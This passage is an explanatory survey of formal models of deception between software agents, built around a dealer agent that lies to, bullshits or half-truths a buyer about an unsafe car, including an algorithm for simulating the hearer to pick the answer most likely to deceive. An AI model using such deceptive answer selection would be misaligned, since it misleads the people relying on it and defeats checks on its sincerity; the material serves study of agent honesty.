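# Deception and announcements in agent communication: how artificial agents use statements and questions to change what others believe and want

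## What it means for one artificial agent to deceive another

Researchers in artificial intelligence, logic and philosophy study deception in agent communication, where one software agent uses a message to give another a belief that the sender takes to be false. Suppose a dealer agent is selling a used car, car1, that it believes is unsafe. A buyer agent asks whether car1 is safe. The dealer can say no, say yes, change the subject, or mention something true that will lead the buyer to think the car is safe. Logicians have separate formulas for these answers, but they still disagree about which ones count as deception.

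The buyer's question consists of a content, the formula safe(car1), and a performative, a label that marks what the sender is doing with the content. The performative ask-if makes the message a question, while tell would make the same content a statement. The idea of a performative comes from speech act theory, which treats speaking as an action that affects the hearer. In *Speech Acts and Rationality*, Cohen and Levesque describe speakers as planning their utterances to achieve their goals, which can include changing what the hearer believes or wants. The plan may fail because, as Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) point out in their lecture slides, a speaker cannot, in general, force a hearer into a desired mental state.

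The dealer and the buyer are both BDI agents, programs that keep explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A BDI agent repeatedly senses its surroundings, updates its beliefs, uses its desires and intentions to decide what to do, and acts on a plan (Heidenreich, 2016, *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*). Each belief is an entry in a store. For example, in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents, a buyer that accepts the dealer's word holds the entry safe(car1)[source(seller)] (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019, *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*).

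In the notation used here, i is the dealer, j is the buyer, and p is the statement "car1 is safe". B_i(p) means that the dealer believes p, and D_i(p) means that it desires p. The dealer in the scene believes that the car is not safe, written B_i(¬p), where ¬ means "not". An agent with a theory of mind also models what other agents believe, want and intend, so beliefs can nest. For example, B_i(B_j(p)) means that the dealer believes that the buyer believes the car is safe. A dealer that wants to make the sale may well want the buyer to believe the car is safe, D_i(B_j(p)), while itself believing that it is not, B_i(¬p). An honest answer will then work against that desire.

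### The assumption of sincerity

Classical speech act theory has little room for such a dealer. Under John Searle's sincerity rule, a speaker who asserts something commits himself to believing it. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, built a stricter version into its agent communication language, FIPA-ACL. There FIPA (2002) defines the performative inform, its equivalent of tell, by a precondition on the sender and an intended effect on the receiver:

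Precondition: B_i(p) ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j(p) ∨ Uif_j(p))

Effect: B_j(p)

The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". To inform a receiver that p, the sender must believe p and must not already think that the receiver has a view on p, whether a firm belief that it is true or false (Bif) or an uncertain leaning either way (Uif). The sender intends the receiver to believe p, but the message doesn't guarantee this. If a dealer informs a buyer that p, the buyer may conclude that the dealer believes p and wants the buyer to believe it too. Whether the buyer then believes p depends on how much it trusts the dealer's sincerity and reliability.

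These definitions bind any agent that claims to follow the standard. A compliant dealer that believes car1 is unsafe, when asked whether it is safe, can say that it is not or, if it does not want the buyer to know, refuse to answer, but it cannot say that the car is safe. FIPA concedes in a footnote that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but excludes those cases from the specification.

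FIPA's requirement that a sender believe what it asserts doesn't fit much of commerce. A dealer profits if the buyer believes p, and the buyer cannot inspect the dealer's beliefs to check that the dealer believes it too. Munindar Singh made this objection to Arcol, the language on which FIPA's is based. He argued that it is unusable wherever sincerity cannot be taken for granted, including in electronic commerce and any kind of negotiation. The standard arguably also makes lying easier, because it entitles the buyer to conclude that the dealer believes p, which is false whenever the dealer is lying.

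Elizabeth Sklar and colleagues, whose work Heidenreich reviews, model lying by changing the conditions on the ordinary performative assert. A separate "lie" performative would not help because performatives are public and, as Sklar and colleagues observe, an agent that announces its lie cannot really lie. In their model, an agent may assert p even though its own knowledge, together with what the hearer has publicly said, supports ¬p, provided it can support p by adding invented arguments. The agent must then remember which arguments it invented for each partner, or it will eventually contradict itself.

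### Lies, bullshit, silence and half-truths

*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) gives the most careful classification of dishonest acts. It uses three operators: B_i(p) means that i believes p, I_i(p) that i intends p, and C_ij(p) that i communicates p to j, in words or by other means. Intention is narrower than desire, because an agent can have conflicting desires but, in this logic, cannot intend a contradiction. Sincere communication is C_ij(p) ∧ B_i(p), and the definition of each dishonest act changes or adds to that formula.

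A lie is a statement the speaker believes false. Sakama and colleagues add the intention that the hearer believe it:

C_ij(p) ∧ B_i(¬p) ∧ I_i(B_j(p))

The last part of the formula excludes jokes and metaphors. The formula does not require the statement to be false, so a dealer that misreads an inspection report, believes a sound car is unsafe, and tells the buyer "Car1 is safe" has lied. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* uses a simpler formula, utters_i(p) ∧ K_i(¬p), where K stands for knowledge and the hearer does not appear. On the usual reading, an agent can only know what is true, so the dealer that misread the report would not be lying. Later in the paper, Caminada loosens knowledge to a belief that the agent can defend against criticism, which brings the two definitions closer.

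Sometimes a liar cannot expect the hearer to believe the lie. Sakama and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher James Mahon. A crime boss has found out that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and tells him there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can hardly intend the agent to believe this. He instead intends the agent to believe that the boss believes it, so the last part of the formula becomes I_i(B_j(B_i(p))).

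Bullshit, a term that both papers take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is a statement made with no belief either way:

C_ij(p) ∧ ¬B_i(p) ∧ ¬B_i(¬p)

The dealer bullshits if it says "That one is safe too" about another car that it has never looked at. Here p is the claim that this car is safe. Caminada explains the difference between lying and bullshitting by how the speaker earns money. A financial adviser on commission gains when the client buys a particular product, and so has a reason to lie or mislead about it. An adviser who charges by the hour gains nothing from recommending one product over another but needs to seem knowledgeable, and if real expertise is hard to acquire, bullshitting is easier. The dealer is closer to the first adviser, so it will usually want its bullshit believed. Sakama and colleagues cover this case with a variant that adds I_i(B_j(p)), the speaker's intention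 that the hearer believe p. They also prove that any statement made with this intention is sincere, a lie or this kind of bullshit, because the speaker believes the statement, believes its negation or believes neither.

Withholding information involves no statement on the point at issue. Let q stand for "the brakes are worn", which the dealer believes:

¬C_ij(q) ∧ B_i(q) ∧ I_i(¬B_j(q))

A dealer that believes a car is unsafe can withhold that belief by asking, "Shall we talk about the price?" Lying always involves withholding too, since a dealer that says the car is safe keeps back its belief that the car is unsafe. The formula for withholding also covers innocent silence, such as a householder not telling a burglar where the valuables are. Sakama and colleagues admit that their logic cannot express the obligation or expectation that would make the dealer's silence worse.

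The half-truth has the longest formula, because the speaker has to predict an inference. Let r stand for "car1 passed its inspection last spring":

C_ij(r) ∧ B_i(r) ∧ I_i(B_j(r)) ∧ ¬B_i(B_j(p)) ∧ B_i(B_j(r → p)) ∧ B_i(¬p) ∧ ¬C_ij(¬p) ∧ I_i(B_j(p))

A dealer agent tells a buyer, "Car1 passed its inspection last spring" (r). The dealer believes r and intends the buyer to believe it too. It does not think the buyer already believes the car is safe (p), but it does think the buyer infers p from r. The dealer believes the car is unsafe (¬p), does not say so, and intends the buyer to conclude that it is safe. Since the dealer believes both r and ¬p, it must consider the buyer's rule r → p mistaken, so the half-truth depends on an error in the buyer's existing beliefs.

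Caminada had earlier described much the same act under the name "deception", but explained differently why it works. People reason by default. They conclude that Tweety flies when told that Tweety is a bird, and withdraw that conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Withholding information from people who reason this way can lead them to wrong conclusions, whereas in classical logic, where new information never cancels an old conclusion, it only leaves them with fewer conclusions. On this account, the buyer's rule may be sensible, and the dealer has only left out the exception to it.

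Sakama and colleagues rank the four acts. An agent should prefer a half-truth, then withholding information, then bullshit, and should lie only if none of these will achieve its objective. They also advise lying as little as possible, because a bigger lie takes the hearer's beliefs further from reality and is easier to detect. If agents follow the ranking, one caught in a half-truth can perhaps still be trusted not to lie, while one caught lying cannot be trusted at all. But the ranking reflects how far the speaker departs from its own beliefs, and the buyer who drives away in car1 is no better off for having heard only true sentences. Caminada similarly considers bullshit weaker than lying in some sense but no less able to distort what people know.

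### Lying without deceiving, deceiving without lying

Each of these formulas describes the speaker alone. None contains B_j(p) as a plain fact, so none settles what the buyer ends up believing. For deception Sakama and colleagues add a causal arrow, ⇒, read as "brings about":

LIE_ij(p) ⇒ B_j(p)

A dealer's lie that "Car1 is safe" deceives the buyer if it causes the buyer to believe the car is safe. A lie that sustains a belief the buyer already had also counts as deception. Parallel formulas define deception by bullshit and by half-truth. Withholding deceives the buyer only if the dealer's silence causes the buyer to believe the negation of what the dealer kept back. The act of withholding itself aims at less, so a buyer that never thinks about the brakes has not been deceived about them.

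A lie therefore doesn't deceive anyone if the hearer disbelieves it. In Heidenreich's example, an estate agent praises the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who turns out to be a skilled carpenter. The estate agent has lied, but the carpenter knows better and isn't deceived. The dealer would also fail to deceive a buyer that had its own mechanic.

A speaker can deceive with a true statement in more than one way. The most familiar is the half-truth, which requires the hearer to trust the speaker. Sarkadi's *Deception* describes another, which works when the hearer thinks the speaker is a liar and so believes the opposite of whatever the speaker says. For example, a dealer who knows that Car1 is unsafe can say so, and the buyer will conclude that it is safe. To do this on purpose, the dealer needs a belief about what the buyer believes about the dealer, which is one level deeper than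 a half-truth requires.

An agent can also deceive another without intending to. In the model of Sarkadi and colleagues, a cautious speaker answers honestly when it rates its chance of deceiving as too low. A sceptical hearer, whose trust in the speaker is 0.4 when it requires 0.75, takes the answer for a lie and believes the opposite, which is what the speaker had originally wanted it to believe. They call this unintended deception. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a distrustful hearer believes the opposite of what it is told. A hearer that distrusted the speaker but stayed undecided would not form the false belief.

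### Intention, success or both

Whether that last case is deception at all depends on the definition, and there is no agreed one. Some authors define deception by what the speaker intends. Sarkadi and colleagues do so, and have a separate definition of successful deception for when the hearer reaches the intended belief. Others look to the result. Babak Firozabadi and colleagues, in work on fraud in trade, wrote B_i(¬p) ∧ E_i(B_j(p)), where E_i means that i brings something about, with no mention of intention, although they had a second version for failed attempts. The philosopher Jonathan Adler also held that deception need not be intentional. Mahon requires success, on the ground that "deceive" is an achievement verb, and most of the authors in Heidenreich's review require intention as well. The three choices sort the dealer's conduct differently:

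| The definition requires | The dealer lies and the buyer disbelieves it | The dealer lies and the buyer believes it | The dealer answers honestly and the buyer concludes the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention only | Deception | Deception | Not deception |
| Success only | Not deception | Deception | Deception |
| Both | Not deception | Deception | Not deception |

Requiring both an intent to deceive and success is closest to ordinary usage, and a dealer that tries but fails can still be said to have attempted deception. This definition is a problem for anyone who wants to police agents, because a dealer that constantly lies to well-informed buyers never counts as deceiving them. A definition that requires only success is too broad, because it also counts an honest dealer as deceptive if a paranoid customer disbelieves it and forms a false belief as a result.

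Joining the two conditions is not enough either. Barry O'Neill's formula, I_i(B_j(p)) ∧ B_i(¬p) ∧ B_j(p), contains both, but it still counts the dealer as a deceiver when the buyer got its false belief from a friend before the dealer spoke. Sakama and colleagues call this "rather odd", and their causal arrow is meant to exclude it. For the same reason, Heidenreich asks for an evidence condition, which requires the deceiver to supply whatever the hearer bases the belief on. None of the formulas for deception he examined, published between 1998 and 2010, met all of his conditions.

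Sakama and colleagues introduce deception as causing a false belief, but their formula refers only to what the speaker believes, not to what is true. Suppose the dealer misreads the report and tells the buyer something that the dealer believes is false but is actually true. If the buyer believes it, the formula counts the buyer as deceived, even though the buyer's new belief is true. However, defining deception this way makes it possible to classify the act without knowing the real state of the car.

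The intention condition is harder for an outside observer to check. Sarkadi gives the example of someone who hates tea but drinks it every day in front of a friend, so that the friend will think he likes it. The friend sees only his behaviour, which is the same as that of someone who likes tea. Sarkadi therefore studies deception with BDI agents, whose beliefs and goals a researcher can write down and inspect. The buyer cannot inspect the dealer's beliefs and goals this way. Language models also come without a readable list of intentions, so researchers who test them have to find other definitions of deception.

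## The rules by which a message changes an agent's beliefs and desires

A formula such as LIE_ij(p) ⇒ B_j(p) records that a lie brought about a belief, but not how. For BDI agents, researchers can specify the steps in between with an operational semantics, a set of rules for how each communicative action changes an agent's internal state. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) gives such rules for AgentSpeak, a logic-based language for BDI agents. Anand Rao's original version of AgentSpeak, introduced in 1996, covered an agent's internal decisions but not communication. Jason, the language of the buyer's entry safe(car1)[source(seller)], is an extended AgentSpeak with a working interpreter.

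### The state of an agent

The rules act on a configuration, ⟨ag, C, M, T, s⟩, which describes one agent at one moment. ag contains the agent's belief base and plan library. C contains its intentions, the events it has not yet dealt with, and the actions it is about to perform. M contains an inbox, an outbox and a list of intentions suspended until a reply arrives. T holds temporary information for the current round of reasoning, and s marks the step the agent has reached. Each message in the inbox has an identifier, the sender's name, a performative and content. A message in the outbox has the addressee's name in place of the sender's.

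An AgentSpeak agent reasons in cycles. It processes one message from the inbox, picks one event, finds the plans that its programmer wrote for that kind of event, and narrows these to the plans whose conditions currently hold. It turns one of them into an intention, or adds it to an existing intention. It then executes one step of one intention, clears away whatever has finished, and starts again. A buyer agent might have this plan:

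+safe(Car) : affordable(Car) <- !buy(Car).

The part before the colon is the triggering event, which here is the buyer coming to believe that some car is safe. The condition affordable(Car) must follow from the buyer's beliefs. The part after the arrow is what the buyer does, and the exclamation mark makes buy(Car) a goal. With this plan, a buyer that believes car1 is affordable needs only the new belief that car1 is safe to acquire the goal of buying it.

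Every belief has a note of its source, which is "percept" if the agent observed the fact, "self" if one of its own plans added the belief, and otherwise the name of the agent that sent it. A belief can have several sources, and a programmer can write plans that require particular ones. If the buyer's plan began with +safe(Car)[mechanic], a message from the dealer alone would not trigger it. The note also gives the buyer a rudimentary nested belief, because safe(car1)[dealer] suggests that the dealer believed the car was safe when it sent the message. Vieira and colleagues add that this is "an indication only, unless agent veracity is guaranteed".

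Before a message has any other effect, it must pass a test that Vieira and colleagues call SocAcc, for "socially acceptable". The programmer writes this test, which takes the sender, the performative and the content, and returns true or false. For a tell, the buyer might check whether the sender is a relevant source on the subject. For an achieve, the receiver might check whether the sender has power over it, or whether it wants to do the sender a favour. If the test returns false, the agent deletes the message and nothing else changes. Vieira and colleagues compare SocAcc with the "cause to believe" and "cause to want" predicates in Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault's 1979 theory of speech acts, which likewise connect what a speaker does with its effect on the hearer.

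### Tell

The dealer sends a message by executing `.send(buyer, tell, safe(car1))` as a step in one of its plans. The rule for sending a tell applies if this action is the next step of the intention the dealer is executing and the performative is not a question, because questions have their own sending rule. The dealer then puts the message in its outbox and removes the action from the intention. Another rule moves the message to the buyer's inbox.

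The buyer's rule for an unsolicited tell applies when the buyer has selected the message, the message is not a reply to an earlier question, and SocAcc accepts it. With i for the dealer and p for safe(car1), two things change:

Belief base: add p[i]

Events: add +p[i]

If the message does answer an earlier question, the buyer also resumes the intention that was waiting for the answer.

This rule only adds beliefs. Jason allows explicit negations in the belief base, so a buyer that already held ¬safe(car1)[mechanic] could also come to hold safe(car1)[dealer]. To give up one of them, the buyer needs a separate belief revision procedure or a plan that does so. The dealer can retract its statement with untell, which removes the dealer from the sources of p, and removes p itself if the dealer was its only source.

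*On the Formal Semantics of Theory of Mind in Agent Communication* (Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2019) adds to ag a theory of mind, in which the agent stores what it thinks others believe and desire. The sender and receiver of a message each update their own. Before sending a tell, the dealer uses the function func_send to estimate whether the buyer will believe p, given its existing model of the buyer and its own relevant beliefs. The dealer then enters B_j(p)[γ] in that model, where γ is a label such as a degree of certainty. When the buyer receives the message, it uses a matching function, func_rec, and enters B_i(p)[γ] in its model of the dealer and p[i] in its belief base. Each new entry raises an event, so an agent can have plans that react to a change in what it thinks another agent believes. The paper leaves both functions for the programmer to define.

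*Distributed Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Da Silva, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) attaches the label γ to whatever an agent infers from a message, because speakers may not be honest. It suggests deriving γ from trust in the speaker or from the speaker's expertise. In the rule for tell, however, γ qualifies only the buyer's belief about what the dealer believes. The rule adds p[i] to the belief base without γ, so a buyer who is only 0.3 certain that the dealer believes the car is safe could still believe safe(car1) and act on it.

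An agent may also hear the same claim from several others. To combine what they believe, da Silva and colleagues compute

γ = δ + (1 − δ) · κ · (n⁺ − n⁻) / (n⁺ + n⁻)

where n⁺ agents believe p, n⁻ agents believe the opposite, and δ is the sum of the certainties attached to the believers, divided by n⁺ + n⁻. The constant κ sets how much agreement counts. If κ is 0.5 and three agents believe p with a certainty of 0.8 each, the combined certainty is 0.9. If a fourth agent believes the opposite, it falls to 0.7. The formula rewards numbers, so three dealers that agree on a lie get the same 0.9 as three independent mechanics, unless the buyer has already marked the dealers down.

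An agent can pass on its model of a third party, using a performative that da Silva and colleagues call share_tom. The receiver adds the entry to its own model with the certainty the sender attached to it. A dealer could use share_tom to give the buyer a false belief about what the mechanic thinks.

Panisson and colleagues designed their rules for cooperation. They define a belief p as shared, from one agent's point of view, when that agent believes p and its model of the other agent also contains p. If the agents trust each other and messages always arrive, a single tell achieves this, whereas the original AgentSpeak method needs at least two. But a single false tell from the dealer also makes the buyer believe p and add p to its model of the dealer, so the definition counts p as shared from the buyer's point of view even though the dealer doesn't believe it.

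### Achieve

A dealer can change what the buyer wants by changing what the buyer believes, as in the plan that turns the belief safe(Car) into the goal !buy(Car). The performative achieve is more direct, because its content is the goal itself. The receiving rule again requires the message to pass the SocAcc check. It leaves the belief base unchanged and raises the event +!g, where g is the goal. This event belongs to no existing intention, so it can start a new one. Vieira and colleagues point out that in AgentSpeak without communication, only a belief change from perception could start a new intention.

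Raising the event does not commit the buyer to the goal. If the buyer has no plan for +!g, or no plan whose condition holds, the formal rules discard the event, although in practice this normally triggers a routine for handling failed plans. A plan can also decline the request. Vieira and colleagues describe an agent with two plans for the same kind of request. Under one condition the agent replies that it has agreed, pursues the goal and reports back when finished. Under another it replies that it cannot do it. They offer this in answer to the worry that accepting messages deprives agents of autonomy. How independent an agent is depends on the plans in its library, most of which its programmer wrote.

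According to the Jason documentation, the interpreter marks a requested goal with its source, so a request from agent b gives agent a the goal !g(10)[source(b)]. A programmer can therefore give a buyer agent a stricter plan for requests from dealers.

In the version by Panisson and colleagues, the sender of an achieve message records that the receiver probably now desires g, D_j(g)[γ], where γ is how likely the receiver is to adopt the goal. The receiver records that the sender desires g, D_i(g). Both entries raise events. Panisson and colleagues write that the receiver can "safely conclude" that the sender has this desire. This is safe only if senders never ask for things they do not want. One of their example plans relies on this conclusion. A supervisor asks a student agent called Bob to read a paper, and Bob will read it if he believes that his supervisor desires this. The request both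 raises the goal and supplies the belief that Bob's plan requires.

A tell can also prompt its receiver to send an achieve, so a lie can affect agents that the liar never contacted. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, a robot in a helicopter sees fire spreading south and tells the commander. That belief triggers a plan in which the commander sends an achieve to a firefighting robot to take up a post in the south. The plan does not require the belief to come from a particular source, so a false report would send the firefighting robot to the wrong part of the building.

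### Ask-if

A question does not change the receiver's belief base, because it asserts nothing. When the buyer asks whether a car is safe, it puts the message ask-if safe(car1) in its outbox and suspends the intention that produced the question, while its other intentions continue. If the dealer's SocAcc accepts the question, the AgentSpeak interpreter composes the reply automatically. It sends tell safe(car1) if safe(car1) follows from the dealer's belief base, and untell safe(car1) if it does not. The rule raises no event, so the dealer does not use its plans to answer.

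With a theory of mind, both agents learn something before anyone has answered. In the rules of Panisson and colleagues, the dealer records that the buyer desires to know whether p. The buyer records that the dealer believes the buyer has this desire, which is one level deeper. Using FIPA's operator Bif_j(p), for a firm belief either way, the new entries are:

In the dealer's model of the buyer: D_j(Bif_j(p))

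In the buyer's model of the dealer: B_i(D_j(Bif_j(p)))

Each entry raises an event, which Panisson and colleagues use to produce answers. In their example, a professor asks students whether they like paper seminars, and each student has one plan for answering yes and another for answering no. A programmer could just as easily write a plan that gives a false answer. The asker can also manipulate the hearer just by asking a question, since this changes the hearer's model of what the asker wants.

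### A false tell and an insincere request, step by step

Suppose the dealer has inspected car1 and holds ¬p, and that it also has a plan for selling cars that includes the action .send(buyer, tell, safe(car1)). The buyer has no belief about p and can afford the car. Its SocAcc accepts messages from the dealer, and it has the plan that turns safe(Car) into !buy(Car). The states then run as follows, with the theory-of-mind entries included:

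| Step | Dealer | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Believes ¬p; the tell is its next action | Has no belief about p |
| The dealer sends the tell | Puts the message in its outbox; adds B_j(p)[γ] to its model of the buyer; raises the event +B_j(p)[γ] | No change |
| The message arrives | Outbox is empty | Message is in the inbox |
| The buyer processes the message | No change | Adds p[i] to its belief base and B_i(p)[γ] to its model of the dealer; raises an event for each |
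| The buyer handles the event +p[i] | Still believes ¬p | Has the goal !buy(car1) |

One message has given the buyer two beliefs, that the car is safe and that the dealer thinks so. The second belief is false whether or not the car is safe. None of these steps uses the dealer's belief ¬p, except perhaps as an input when func_send predicts the buyer's reaction. If the dealer had believed p, the buyer would have ended up in the same state.

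An insincere achieve is a request for something the sender does not want. Let g stand for "a mechanic has inspected car1". The dealer desires ¬g, because an inspection would reveal that the car is unsafe, but it believes no mechanic is free before the sale. It sends the buyer an achieve with content g, as if it had nothing to hide. It then adds D_j(g) to its model of the buyer, with a γ that reflects how likely it thinks the buyer is to adopt the goal.

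The buyer accepts the message. It adds D_i(g) to its model of the dealer, leaves its belief base unchanged, and raises two events, one for that entry and one for the goal, +!g. To handle +!g, it finds a plan for arranging an inspection, but the plan requires an available mechanic. There is none, so the buyer discards the event and never adopts the goal. It still keeps the entry D_i(g), so it falsely believes that the dealer wants an inspection. If it also has a rule that sellers who want inspections have safe cars, it will infer p, even though the message never mentioned safety. The dealer is taking a risk, because if a mechanic is available, the buyer may adopt g and have the car inspected.

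### What a rule against lying would need

The rule for sending a tell would need a further condition on the sender's beliefs to exclude lying. The condition bs_i ⊨ p, where bs_i is the dealer's belief base and ⊨ means "supports", would let the dealer send p only if it believes p, which excludes both lies and bullshit. The weaker condition bs_i ⊭ ¬p would block p only if the dealer believes ¬p, so it would exclude lies but allow bullshit. Neither condition would exclude a half-truth such as "Car1 passed its inspection last spring", because the dealer believes it.

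AgentSpeak's sending rules contain neither condition. KQML, the older language from which AgentSpeak takes most of its performatives, had something like the stronger one. Vieira and colleagues report that the semantics Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin gave KQML in 1994 required the sender of a tell to believe its content. The sender of an ask-if had to want to know whether the receiver believed the content, which excludes questions asked only for effect. Vieira and colleagues dropped both requirements when they rewrote the performatives as rules for an interpreter. Their rule for sending an achieve doesn't require the sender to desire the goal either.

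The sender's beliefs matter only in the automatic reply to a question. If the buyer asks about safe(car1) and the dealer believes ¬safe(car1), the interpreter will send untell safe(car1), because safe(car1) does not follow from the dealer's belief base. This reply is honest but not very informative, because a dealer that had never looked at the car would send the same one. The dealer can also withhold an answer if its SocAcc rejects the question. It cannot lie through this rule as it stands, but its programmer can get around that by writing a plan that adds safe(car1) to the belief base as a note to itself before the buyer asks, or by redefining what the performatives do, which Jason allows. In models of deceptive answering, the speaker instead works out which reply will produce the belief it wants the asker to hold.

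### Whether an outsider could check

Adding a sincerity condition to the rules would not solve the problem if nobody could tell whether an agent complied. Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh both raised this objection in 1998 against FIPA's language and KQML. The standards define messages by the mental states of the agents, and there is no general way to determine what mental states a piece of software has. Vieira and colleagues give the example of an old program inside a wrapper that lets it exchange KQML or FIPA messages with modern agents. Nobody has defined what it would mean for such a program to believe that a car is safe, so nobody can show whether its tell messages are sincere. Singh also complained that agents in commerce have reasons to break a sincerity rule, but the objection about mental states is more basic because it would apply even if every agent meant to obey.

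Vieira and colleagues respond by limiting the claim to one language. An AgentSpeak agent believes p if p follows from its belief base, so anyone who can read the belief base can check whether the agent believes p. They also show that two agents with suitable plans will each eventually believe b and believe that the other believes it, provided that each accepts the other's messages and has no plans that interfere. The drawback is that the rules formally cover only AgentSpeak agents.

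Even within AgentSpeak, this helps the buyer little, because it still cannot read the dealer's belief base. An auditor with access to the program could, but would find only entries that the programmer has named, and the programmer could store the dealer's real assessment of the car under some other name. The AgentSpeak rules also avoid the problem of checking sincerity partly by not requiring sincerity, so a dealer that sends a false tell still follows every rule. Vieira and colleagues accept that it is much harder to program agents for open systems, where others are self-interested and cannot be trusted, and that their language "does not automatically solve all those problems".

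### Defining messages by public commitments

Singh proposed basing the meaning of messages on social relations between agents instead of their private states. In a commitment-based semantics, a dealer that tells the buyer p makes a public commitment to the buyer that p is true. An observer who has a log of the messages and can examine the car can judge whether the dealer has kept its commitment, without knowing how the dealer works inside. Vieira and colleagues concede that this approach may suit general-purpose languages such as KQML and FIPA's, where agents can have any internal design.

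Singh's earlier book chapter *Communications* (1994) has a formal precursor of this idea. It defines when a speech act is satisfied, as distinct from when it merely occurs. An assertion is satisfied if its content is true at the moment the speaker finishes making it. A question is satisfied when the hearer supplies the true answer. The speaker's beliefs do not appear in the condition for assertions, so it classifies the dealer's statements differently from FIPA's requirement that the sender believe p:

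| What the dealer does | Does it believe what it says? | Is what it says true? |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that an unsafe car is safe | No | No |
| Says in good faith that an unsafe car is safe | Yes | No |
| Believes a safe car is unsafe, and says it is safe | No | Yes |
| Says truthfully that an unsafe car passed its inspection last spring | Yes | Yes |

A test of truth treats a dealer that lies the same as one that makes an honest mistake. That may be acceptable to a buyer who wants its money back, because the car is equally unsafe in both cases. But the test cannot distinguish between a lie, an honest error and bullshit, because they differ only in what the speaker believes. It also passes an attempted lie that happens to be true, and a half-truth in which the dealer has committed itself only to the result of last spring's inspection. Nor does it catch withholding, unless another rule obliges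 the dealer to speak, because a dealer that sends no message makes no commitment.

A designer could make the dealer commit to believing p as well as to p. The buyer would then have grounds for complaint against an insincere dealer. But to prove a breach, it would have to find out what the dealer believed, and commitments were supposed to avoid that difficulty.

Requests are harder to define by public facts alone. In *Communications*, a directive (the class of messages that includes "achieve") is satisfied if its content comes true and, until it does, the hearer intends to bring it about and knows how to. The hearer's intention is as private as the dealer's beliefs. The condition leaves out the dealer's desires, so the insincere request for an inspection is satisfied if the buyer arranges one and unsatisfied if no mechanic is free.

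## How a speaker chooses a deceptive answer by simulating the hearer

In AgentSpeak, a dealer replies automatically, without considering what the buyer will conclude from its answer. Sarkadi and colleagues add that step in their 2019 model. The dealer predicts what the buyer would conclude from each possible answer, looks for one that leads to the conclusion it wants, and attempts the deception only if it considers success likely enough.

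Much of the same group had already programmed a car dealer that could lie, bullshit or deceive (Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2018, *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*). They treated only deception as requiring a theory of mind, since an agent can lie or bullshit without a model of its hearer. The dealer was completely certain about the buyer and did not simulate the buyer's reasoning, so it could not allow for the buyer's distrust or for mistakes in its own model of the buyer. The 2019 model adds a number for the distrust and another for the possible mistakes.

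The later model also borrows from two psychological theories of human deception. Information Manipulation Theory 2 describes how a speaker selects part of the available information to convey a whole meaning (*Pars Pro Toto*), and how a hearer reconstructs the whole from that part (*Totum Ex Parte*). Interpersonal Deception Theory supplies the social factors, which include the hearer's trust, the speaker's communicative skill and the speaker's cognitive load. Sarkadi and colleagues include trust and skill but leave cognitive load for later work. Sarkadi (2024) explains in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* that the two theories differ on load. According to Information Manipulation Theory 2, lying takes no more mental effort than telling the truth, while Interpersonal Deception Theory holds that a speaker under load leaks clues that contradict the message. In *AVCORP*, Saad,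 Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw on both theories to label deceptive tactics in a social game and to train a language model to detect deceivers.

### The two agents and three preconditions

Let c stand for "the buyer should buy car1". The dealer and the buyer start with these mental states:

| | Dealer (i) | Buyer (j) |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | p → c, ¬p, ¬c | p → c, but neither p nor ¬p |
| Desire | B_j(c) | B_j(p) ∨ B_j(¬p) |
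| Possible actions | Say p or say ¬p | Ask whether p |
| Model of the other agent | The buyer believes p → c | The dealer has a belief about p |

Both agents think that a safe car is worth buying. The dealer believes that car1 is unsafe and not worth buying, but wants the buyer to conclude that it should buy the car. The buyer wants to form a belief about whether the car is safe.

Sarkadi and colleagues set three preconditions for a deceptive exchange. One, which they call the "known unknown", is that the buyer knows it lacks some information, which is why it asks. They consider this a weak requirement, because a dealer could also volunteer a misleading fact that the buyer had never thought to ask about.

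The "unknown unknown" precondition is stronger, because it requires that the buyer not yet be aware of c, the conclusion the dealer wants it to reach. The dealer could not cause a buyer to believe c if the buyer already believed it, and a buyer that already believed ¬c would have to decide which belief to give up, which the model has no procedure for. The dealer in the 2019 model can therefore only give the buyer a new false belief, which leaves out a good deal of ordinary deception. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose definition Sarkadi quotes, also count it as deception to make someone keep a false belief, lose a true one or fail to acquire a true one.

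The remaining precondition is that the dealer has a theory of the buyer's mind. Without one, the dealer might still say something that leads the buyer to a false conclusion, but Sarkadi and colleagues would attribute this to chance, because the dealer could not have predicted the effect.

### Trying out each answer

The dealer's theory of mind combines two accounts that psychologists developed from studying children. In theory-theory, a child understands other people using a stock of beliefs about what they think and want. In simulation theory, the child imagines being in the other person's place and sees what follows. The dealer stores a model of the buyer's beliefs, Π_j, which serves as the theory. It simulates the buyer by adding a hypothetical answer to that model and deriving the consequences.

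An algorithm called Simulate ToM does this for one answer, x. It returns "true" if the following holds, where ∪ means "together with":

Π_j ∪ {x} ⊨ c

The simulation relies on the assumption that the buyer will believe whatever the dealer says, which Sarkadi and colleagues call the Trust Rule.

A second algorithm, Pars Pro Toto, uses Simulate ToM to choose what to say:

1. Take one of the possible answers and simulate the buyer's response to it.
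2. If the simulated buyer concludes c, estimate the chance that the deception will succeed.
3. If the estimate reaches the dealer's threshold, keep this answer.
4. If no answer has survived once the dealer has tried them all, choose at random among the answers that would not lead the buyer to c.

Suppose the dealer first simulates answering "not safe". Its model of the buyer contains the rule p → c, and adding ¬p to that rule yields nothing about c. The dealer treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so it predicts that the buyer will not come to believe c. It then simulates answering "safe". The simulated buyer derives c from p and p → c, which is what the dealer wants. Sarkadi and colleagues call this backward induction, the game theory term for reasoning from final outcomes back to the first move. With only one move to plan, the dealer just tests each answer in turn.

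They implemented the model in Jason, where the dealer's simulation needs little more than this rule:

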